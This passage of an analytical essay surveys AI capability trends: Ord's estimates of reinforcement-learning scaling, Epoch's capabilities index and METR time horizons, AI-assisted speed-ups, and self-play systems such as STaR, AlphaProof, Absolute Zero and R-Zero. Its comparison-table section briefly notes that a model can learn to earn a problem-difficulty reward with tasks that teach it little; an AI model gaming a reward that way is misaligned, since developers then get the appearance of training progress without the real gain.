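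Still, Ord's figures give a rough idea of what the overhang was worth. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to parity increases it a hundredfold. On those figures, this has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by about 4.6 (the cube root of 100), which takes 1.1 years at fourfold growth a year. So 3.3 years of growth in reinforcement learning compute would yield about as much progress as one year of growth in pretraining compute. The developer would still use less compute this way, because total training compute only doubles instead of rising about 4.6 times.

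Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected one more tenfold increase before then that would add relatively little to the total. His revised version the next month allowed for one or two.

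### The first step was worth more than the slope suggests

Ord's slopes describe what happens once a model already reasons at length. His comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model it probably came from shows the effect of the switch itself. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better for answers of the same length, but it could make good use of answers about 30 times longer, and most of its improvement came from those.

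At the usual rate of 60 points per hundredfold increase in inference compute, using 30 times as many tokens would add about 44 points on AIME. A small amount of reinforcement learning made that gain available almost immediately. The gain looks much more like a jump than anything on the later curves, though users pay for the longer answers every time they ask a question.

The gains from reinforcement learning are also hard to separate from the gains from longer thinking. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained. If o1's did too, longer thinking contributed to some of the rise that Ord credits to reinforcement learning.

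### How much a reward can teach

Ord thinks the underlying reason for the shallow slope is that reinforcement learning gets little information from its compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he estimates that it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

Pretraining corrects the model after every token, while in reinforcement learning the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was correct. That result provides at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits, because most attempts end in an expected failure. Longer tasks provide even less information per token.

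But a bit of reward can improve a model far more than a bit of text. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits of correctness rewards, or about 0.7 megabytes, yet it scored twice as high on AIME as the conventionally trained model. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is unrelated to competition mathematics, whereas every reward bears on it directly. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can gain when it already has most of the knowledge it needs.

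### Objections to Ord's estimate

Ord read his numbers off OpenAI's o1 graphs, and one complaint is that these are marketing charts. The first version of the graphs had no figures on the compute axes, so he inferred the hundredfold range from the spacing. His revised analysis includes a later copy from OpenAI with relative figures, which confirm that range.

A more serious weakness is that all the training curves come from one company, OpenAI, and Ord admits that he can't check the others. He argues that rival methods probably don't scale much better, since rival models are about as good as OpenAI's. But a rival whose method scales better could reach the same level with less reinforcement learning. His evidence on GPT-5 is weaker still. On two tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. Ord infers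 that tenfold figure from the pattern, so the comparison can't also confirm the pattern.

The slope is also specific to the method OpenAI was using at the time. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model exceeded the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the compute. If xAI's claim of a sixfold efficiency gain for Grok 4 is right, that gain was worth almost as much as a tenfold increase in chips, and it cost far less. Tan and colleagues, who used only GRPO, leave open whether better algorithms could change the scaling substantially. Ord's arithmetic shows that buying progress with chips alone soon becomes unaffordable, but it doesn't predict how quickly researchers will reduce the number of chips needed.

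Finally, AIME is a short test with a fixed range of difficulty, so the percentage points a model gains from a given increase in compute depend partly on how many of the problems are slightly too hard for it.

### Measuring the gain against people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, avoids that last problem in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* by measuring progress against the spread of human ability. He estimates from o1-preview, o1 and o3 that each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of about one standard deviation. One standard deviation takes a person from the middle of a group to about the 84th percentile, and a second takes them to about the 98th.

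Ord's estimate is open to dispute because it depends on which compute he counts. In his illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. If that 9% produced a gain of one standard deviation and the trend continued, a tenfold increase in total compute would produce a gain of 27 standard deviations, which is absurd. The estimate therefore only makes sense as a measure of the gain from reinforcement learning compute. It doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in total training compute would help once reinforcement learning already accounts for half of that total.

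### What a smooth curve can hide

These results suggest that the average score probably won't jump at an unforeseen threshold if a developer adds compute gradually while keeping a stable recipe, a fixed model and familiar tasks. Jones found the same in Hex.

Capability can still rise suddenly if a company adds a lot of compute at once, especially on the steep part of an S-curve.

Averages also hide what happens on individual tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model Gemma on mathematics, its average score on the planning task BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its successes on one BoxNet puzzle rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024 attempts. If a task like that had mattered economically, the change would have looked like a jump, and nobody could have predicted it from the average.

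Each curve also applies to only one training recipe. Changing the recipe can raise the ceiling, as the rounding fix did, and nobody could have predicted that from the old curve, however much data they had. A fundamentally different way of learning from experience would have its own curve, and the existing fits give no information about where its ceiling or steep section would be.

A developer would probably get some warning, since a curve fitted to a short training run can indicate whether a new recipe has a higher ceiling. But the warning could come late, because larger batches and longer answers both did worse than the alternatives at first and only overtook them with more compute. A team that tested them briefly might have dropped them. Outsiders would know even less, because companies rarely publish their training curves.

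## Whether reasoning models broke the trend in AI capability

Because companies rarely publish their training curves, outsiders mostly have to look for a jump in the test scores of finished models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Progress has clearly been faster since about then. It is less clear whether capability also jumped at the time, or how much of the faster progress came from the new training method.

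### How far ahead the first reasoning models were

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, to put models from different years on one scale. Few models have been tested on all of the benchmarks, so the method uses models tested on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then gives each model a single score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

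In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 1.27 years later and scored 4.2 points more, a pace of 3.3 points a year. At that pace, the best model of September 2024 would have scored 130.8. o1-preview scored 135.2, which put it 1.4 years ahead of the trend.

Other reasonable choices of the earlier trend give quite different answers. The table also includes the full version of o1, from December 2024.

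| Earlier trend | Points a year | Lead of o1-preview | Lead of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Epoch's fit to the best models before April 2024, continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.3 | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Best models without long reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.5 years | 1.3 years |

The first trend is slow because it starts just after a big advance. GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, but over the next year the record rose only 0.8 points, to Claude 3 Opus's score in February 2024. A trend that starts from GPT-3.5 rises 5 points a year and puts o1-preview 0.8 years ahead. A trend based only on the ten weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 14 points a year and cuts the lead to less than two months. AlexNet's lead in image recognition also depended on the choice of trend.

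GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The pace of progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 7.3 points a year if GPT-4's score was 120.8, and zero if it was 130.1.

The third trend in the table includes some models released after o1-preview, so nobody could have used it as a forecast, but it shows what developers were achieving without long reasoning. Epoch's 90% prediction interval around that trend runs from 127 to 138 for mid-September 2024, and both o1-preview and o1-mini fall within it. The full o1 was the first reasoning model clearly above the interval, scoring 142.7 when the upper limit was about 139. None of these models was close to ten years ahead of any of the trends.

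### The change of pace in 2024

To look for a change in the rate of progress, Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The new pace is 1.85 times the old one, with a 90% range from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch rounds this to a speed-up of nearly 90%.

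Epoch's estimated date for the bend is five months before the first reasoning model, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the change. Even the end of the 90% range, 19 August 2024, is before that model. But Epoch required the two lines to meet, so its method could not show a sudden jump. If the record jumped in September and then rose faster, the method would place the bend some time before the jump.

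Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It fitted eight types of curve to early data and compared how well they predicted later scores. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. These lines showed a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove that there was a jump.

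With the data from September 2026, the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by about 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The lines cross around February 2024 if extended backwards, so Epoch's first method should find a bend in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September 2024.

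A dating problem may also have moved the bend in the trend. The first analysis lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date of May 2024. In the newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. If the first analysis gave the September score to the May release, its record score rises about four months too early.

Still, progress probably sped up before reasoning models, or separately from them. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best models without long reasoning improved by about 3 points a year. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, they improved by 11 points a year. Some of the later models may have learned from text written by reasoning models, but that cannot explain the gains of spring 2024.

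### Reasoning models and the models they came from

The models in the record come from different companies and differ in pretraining. Comparing a reasoning model with a conventional one built on the same base shows the effect of the change in training more directly. Epoch scores DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1. R1, which shares V3's pretrained model and came out less than four weeks later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress for models without long reasoning, and the 90% ranges of the two scores do not overlap.

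OpenAI reportedly built o1 on GPT-4o. o1-preview scored 6.7 points higher than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, again about a year's progress. The full o1 scored 13.3 points higher than the November version, or about two years' progress. Much of OpenAI's gain therefore came in the three months between o1-preview and o1, when it was improving a method it already had.

These gains look larger than the step in the record because GPT-4o and V3 were no longer the best conventional models when their reasoning versions came out. The gains also include the effect of letting the model write much longer answers.

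### How long a task AI can complete

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures capability in more natural units. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. Epoch reproduces METR's original series, which can be used to calculate how quickly the horizon doubled in different periods.

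| Period | Time horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.4 seconds to 5.4 minutes | about 170 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 18.7 minutes | about 260 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18.7 minutes to 4.8 hours | about 130 days |

Horizons did not jump when reasoning models arrived. Extrapolating the slow trend of 2023 and early 2024 gives a horizon of 23 minutes in September 2024, and o1-preview's was 22 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes the next month. The full o1, at 39 minutes, was about three months ahead of the slow trend, and o3, at 91 minutes in April 2025, was about ten months ahead.

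Progress clearly sped up, but the size of the speed-up depends on the period used for comparison. Doubling became twice as fast as in the slow period after GPT-4, but only about 30% faster than from 2019 to 2023. Epoch fitted METR's data itself and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. It still found faster progress when it repeated the test on METR's revised task set, version 1.1.

These estimates are rough, ranging from under two hours to more than 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed the high upper limit to limited test data. The model's horizon was only 27 minutes when it had to succeed 80% of the time, about the same as older models'.

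METR's test is now too easy to measure the best models. According to Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, the longest horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026 and had been doubling every 129 days since 2023. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether progress has sped up again since then.

### Why single tests leap

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more suddenly than the index. Globaia's charts show the best score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, going from 18% to 98.5%, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from under 2% to more than half. Such leaps can happen while underlying ability rises steadily. Epoch's index of mathematical ability uses this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

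**chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Imagine a benchmark on which every question has a difficulty of 160 and a is 0.3. A model with an ability of 150 scores 5%, one at 160 scores 50%, and one at 170 scores 95%. If ability rises by 14 points a year, the score climbs from 5% to 95% in 17 months, and most of the rise takes less than nine. Before and after that, the benchmark barely moves. An index that combines many benchmarks of different difficulty rises more smoothly because some are always in their steep middle stretch.

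Test conditions also vary. Epoch scores some models at their highest reasoning setting, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens to think and Claude Opus 4.5 32,000. METR gave both 16,000. When a company reports a record on one benchmark, some of the improvement may come from more thinking time or better tools, so the score may not be comparable with last year's.

Equal gains in points on the index need not mean equal gains in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. A straight line on the index is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line in the speed of aeroplanes. METR's horizons are measured in hours, so they support the finding of a speed-up without relying on the index's scale.

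Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. The one measure on which Epoch found no speed-up, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models to do this. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, too little to detect a modest change. Another Epoch study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

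### A second speed-up in 2026

The index followed the faster trend that began with o1 until the middle of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when that trend predicted 162. In November, Globaia showed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, while Epoch's trend would have reached only about 168. The new record was therefore roughly five months ahead of the trend, at the edge of the 90% prediction interval. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and tests. Globaia's chart now has GPT-4 at 122, about 4 points lower than in Epoch's September data.

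METR published a separate study in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the study's main estimate, that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia puts the growth at about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after, on Anthropic's version of the index. The earlier rate was already the fast pace of the reasoning era, so this would roughly double it again.

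METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the second speed-up, which is still under way. Its rough guess is that 80% of this speed-up comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. If so, the speed-up is weak evidence of what a new training method can do.

It may also be smaller than it looks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favours easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

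Even for this period, a one-time jump in capability and a faster trend are hard to tell apart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models METR tested rule out that interpretation.

### What else could explain the faster pace

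Reinforcement learning became important at the same time as longer thinking, and Epoch cannot separate their effects. Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor suggests that longer thinking accounted for most of the early gain. But reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of longer thinking, so the two explanations are largely compatible, though they lead to different predictions. A model that thinks 30 times longer gets a one-time improvement, and another such improvement requires another 30-fold increase in the cost of each answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts the growth of time horizons at around tenfold a year, suggests that longer thinking may be speeding up progress only temporarily.

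Revenue growth is a weaker explanation for the speed-up in 2024. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips and experiments, but the biggest increases came after progress in capability had sped up, and were partly a result of the better models. Better training data could explain some of the improvement in conventional models during 2024, but its contribution seems to have built up over many years, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden change.

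The forum commenter Matheus Popst suggests that progress may be temporarily fast because companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, an explanation closer to the argument from overhang. He adds that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI was any real help to researchers, so AI assistance cannot explain the first acceleration.

From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 the following June, the record score rose by 15 points a year, as fast as before. If the gains had come only from a one-time overhang, they should have slowed as companies used it up, and xAI claimed in July 2025 to have already brought reinforcement learning up to the scale of pretraining. Other companies may still have had compute to shift to reinforcement learning, or AI-assisted research may have kept up the pace as the overhang ran out.

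The record fits a lasting increase in the rate of progress better than a one-time jump in capability. By June 2026, the best model was about 19 points above the projected trend for models without long reasoning, or nearly three years ahead of it. About a quarter of that gap existed when o1-preview came out. The rest built up over the next 21 months, through 12 record-setting models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

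## AlphaProof and Absolute Zero: models that practise on problems they make themselves

A model that wrote its own problems could ease the shortage of tasks that was slowing reinforcement learning in 2025, and it could make the problems harder as it improved. Language models have come closest to this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### Expert iteration

Much of this work is based on expert iteration, the loop that AlphaZero used for self-play. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the slow tree search the expert and the network that learns from it the apprentice.

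Each round is therefore ordinary imitation learning, except that the program creates the expert it imitates. The gap between the expert and the apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, so the loop works only if the expert keeps improving, as it did in Hex. A network that had learned to imitate a plain search won 87 of 162 games against it. With that network as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the amount of plain search instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

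The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used the same number of simulations. MoHex 1.0 came from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero's version of the loop, which used about 100,000 times more computation.

### STaR: the same loop for written reasoning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted expert iteration to reasoning in ordinary language. (Other researchers had already used it for formal proofs.) Their method has no tree search to imitate, so an answer key takes over the expert's role:

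1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for every problem in a set.
2. The program keeps the attempts with correct answers and discards the rest.
3. It trains the original model to imitate the attempts it kept.
4. The retrained model tries the problems again, including the ones it failed.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 one-digit sums, 1,000 two-digit sums and 1,000 three-digit sums, and the model at first solves 600 of the one-digit sums, 10 of the two-digit sums and none of the three-digit sums. Training on those 610 solutions might raise its success rate to 30% on two-digit sums and 1% on three-digit sums. The next round would then give it 300 correct two-digit solutions and 10 correct three-digit solutions to learn from. In this way, getting better at shorter sums lets the model start learning longer ones.

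The real experiment, with a model of 6 billion weights, showed this step-by-step pattern. To speed up learning, the team showed the model the correct answer to each problem it failed and had it write reasoning that led there. The model then trained on that reasoning as if it had not been shown the answer. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. On a test of common sense, its score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, about level with a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. On school mathematics problems, it reached only 10.7%.

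Several weaknesses of STaR reappear in later systems. Without hints, the loop stops once the model solves no new problems. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop, even on arithmetic. Checking only the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that is right by luck, which matters on a five-way multiple-choice test, where guessing is right 20% of the time. When the team sampled more varied attempts to collect more correct answers, it also collected more bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

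### How AlphaProof got 80 million problems

STaR also needed people to supply all the questions and answers. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-prover, needed far less from people for each problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's results in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method more than 15 months later.

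AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A user starts with a statement and applies tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, to show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes P and Q, and another splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. A proof is complete when no goals remain, and Lean's core program, the kernel, verifies every step.

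AlphaProof learned from human data before it started to practise. DeepMind pretrained its network, a transformer with 3 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The network then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean.

A Go program can reach every position from an empty board, but proofs have no common starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large and varied supply of statements. Very few existed in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on them to do the same. DeepMind then improved this translator with a loop modelled on STaR. The translator attempted problems that already had a correct Lean version, a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct version, and the translations it proved equivalent became new training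 examples.

The finished translator turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. On a sample of Olympiad problems, it translated only 60% correctly on the first try. These mistakes did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a definite mathematical claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

### Alternating search and training

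Practice then followed a loop much like AlphaZero's:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and asks for either a proof or a disproof, at random. It favours statements that AlphaProof has not tried or has solved only some of the time.
2. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search explores the most promising ones. The search ends when it finds a proof or disproof or uses up its budget, which grows after failures.
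3. The program discards failed attempts and adds the successful proofs and disproofs to the training data.
4. The network trains on this material, mixed with 10% human proof steps, and guides the next searches.

AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. If a goal splits into parts that need three and eight more tactics, its score is −8, not −11, because only the longest part counts. The scoring therefore favors splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

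The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, so DeepMind used more compute to make the problems than to practise on them. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

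### Practising on variants of a single problem

When search alone doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof keeps training while it works on it. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. Gemini builds further variants from the most promising ones, up to several hundred thousand for each problem. AlphaProof then runs its whole training loop on the original problem and its variants together.

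Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Average TPU time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
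| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute grows 360,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom. On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase adds four to five points, so training on variants continues the log-linear trend of plain search without improving on it. On the Putnam problems, the last tenfold increase adds almost 11 points, more than double the average. That is about 20 extra problems out of 189, too few to show that returns are increasing.

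### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave full marks to each solution.

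Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than contestants get. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand. That help was probably not decisive, because in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof could not produce the answer by itself. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved 98–99% of the candidates on two problems but only 7% on the hardest.

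AlphaProof scored far above the trend on miniF2F, a standard set of school-competition problems written in formal languages. Hubert and colleagues list earlier bests of 36.6% and 41.0% from 2022 and 43.4% from 2024, an improvement of about 3.4 percentage points a year. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of the problems with two minutes of search. If it had reached that level by the 2024 Olympiad, it was roughly 16 years ahead of the trend.

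That would be a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. The trend rests on three results, and DeepMind tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of the problems. Two rival provers from spring 2025 scored 80.7% and 88.9%, so others had made up most of the difference before DeepMind published its method. On the harder Putnam problems, though, those rivals solved only 1.6% and 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% after two minutes.

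Much of AlphaProof's lead probably came from a rich company applying resources that smaller teams did not have, as with AlphaGo. DeepMind had thousands of chips, a million problems that people had already written, and a language model good enough to translate them. The basic loop does not explain the lead, since the program that scored 36.6% in 2022 also used expert iteration.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the tasks

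Most of AlphaProof's problems began as problems written by people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes these as well, by having a single language model invent coding puzzles and then try to solve them.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For instance, a program might reverse a list and drop its first item, which turns [3, 5, 8] into [5, 3]. The model practises three kinds of reasoning:

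- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python, the programming language, checks the model's programs and rejects any that crash, use forbidden packages or give a different output when run a second time. Running a valid program produces the correct answer, so the model can set a puzzle without being able to solve it. The team supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

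To judge a new puzzle's difficulty, the model attempts it several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the puzzle is:

**reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1**

With eight attempts, the model gets a reward of 0.875 for setting a puzzle that it solves once, 0.125 for one that it solves seven times, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest puzzle that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks get the most. But the model usually fails all eight attempts at a very hard puzzle. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, so the model does best by setting puzzles that it can solve about 26% of the time.

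The team scored the models on human-written coding and mathematics tests that they had not practised for. The figures below average the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

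Absolute Zero's 7-billion-weight coding model did slightly better than the best comparable model that had practised on human-written problems, which scored 48.6. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero scored only about 46.8 when it started from the same version. Self-made puzzles were therefore roughly as useful as tens of thousands of human-written problems.

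The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because the model had practised only on code. The coding model's average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human coding problems. But four of those six started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Absolute Zero's advantage was large but smaller than the comparison with all six suggests.

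"Zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The Qwen models had already learned from human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on that earlier training. Among the coding models, larger ones gained more, and the smallest seemed to stop improving on the kinds of puzzle it practised on after about 200 training steps. Llama gained little, though it also gained only 4.5 points from practice on human problems. These tests do not show whether the pretrained model could already have found the same answers with many more attempts, so the earlier dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities applies here.

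### Opponent, rules and winner

R-Zero, another 2025 system, also drops the outside checker. One copy of a pretrained model, the challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers them. Because no program can determine the right answer, R-Zero uses agreement among the solver's attempts instead.

These systems resemble self-play in Go, but each has to find substitutes for parts of the game:

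| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the challenge | A copy of itself | Translated human problems and their variants | Programs the model writes | Questions from another copy |
| Rules | Go | Lean | Python | None outside the model |
| What decides success | The final position | Lean's kernel | Python | The solver's most common answer |

In Go, an opponent of equal strength automatically provides a challenge of the right difficulty. Systems that write their own problems need a special reward for getting the difficulty right, and a model can learn to earn that reward with tasks that teach it little. Practice against a stronger Go opponent is also useful by definition, because the goal is to win at Go, whereas practice on self-made problems is useful only if the skills carry over to something else.

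### How such a loop could beat smooth returns

Most of the curves that researchers have fitted to reinforcement learning come from training on fixed sets of problems, and a model learns less from a fixed set as it improves. New problems at the right difficulty could keep the model improving quickly. If it also wrote better problems as it got better at solving them, progress might even speed up.

Suppose the first 10 units of compute improve a model by one step. With log-linear returns, reaching the second step takes 100 units in total, and reaching the third takes 1,000. If a self-feeding loop instead gained one step from every 10 units, 1,000 units would bring 100 steps. A company with many spare chips could then make a very large jump in capability.

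No experiment so far has shown returns like that. AlphaZero creates its own increasingly strong opponents, but its rating in Andy Jones's Hex experiments still rose log-linearly with compute. AlphaProof's scores on past Olympiad problems did too, even when it had hundreds of thousands of variants to practise on. New problems can let a model keep improving smoothly with more compute without making it improve any faster.

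Problems that models make themselves could still cause a jump in capability by reducing the time developers wait for people to write tasks. If a shortage of tasks is holding back reinforcement learning, a developer that can generate good ones automatically can use its spare chips immediately. AlphaProof's translator did something like this for competition mathematics, producing about 80 Lean statements for every human problem.

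### Why the gains level off or reverse

Without an exact checker, the loop tends to stop working after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero usually stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, with its performance drifting back towards that of the pretrained model.

Bad questions are part of the reason. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check whether they made sense. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

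R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But a model's answers also disagree when a question is invalid. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, and an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. To test the effect, the researchers compared training a small model on 1,273 questions with training it on a repaired version of them. They concluded that invalid questions had contributed to the solver's decline.

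Majority voting can also make mistakes more common, because if 60% of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer, the loop treats that answer as correct. Lean and Python avoid this problem because their checks don't depend on how often the model gives an answer.

Even a perfect checker would not guarantee varied questions. *R-Diverse* found that a challenger can write questions that look different but call for the same few skills. Its version of the loop compares questions by the skills the solver uses, not by their wording, and it kept improving for all five rounds of the experiment. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would continue.

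The solver's answers can also become too uniform. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a solver that came to solve most problems either every time or never. This left the problem-writer with few problems of intermediate difficulty to aim for, and self-play ended at about the same solve rate as ordinary reinforcement learning. A different training method kept the solver's answers varied and the loop stable.

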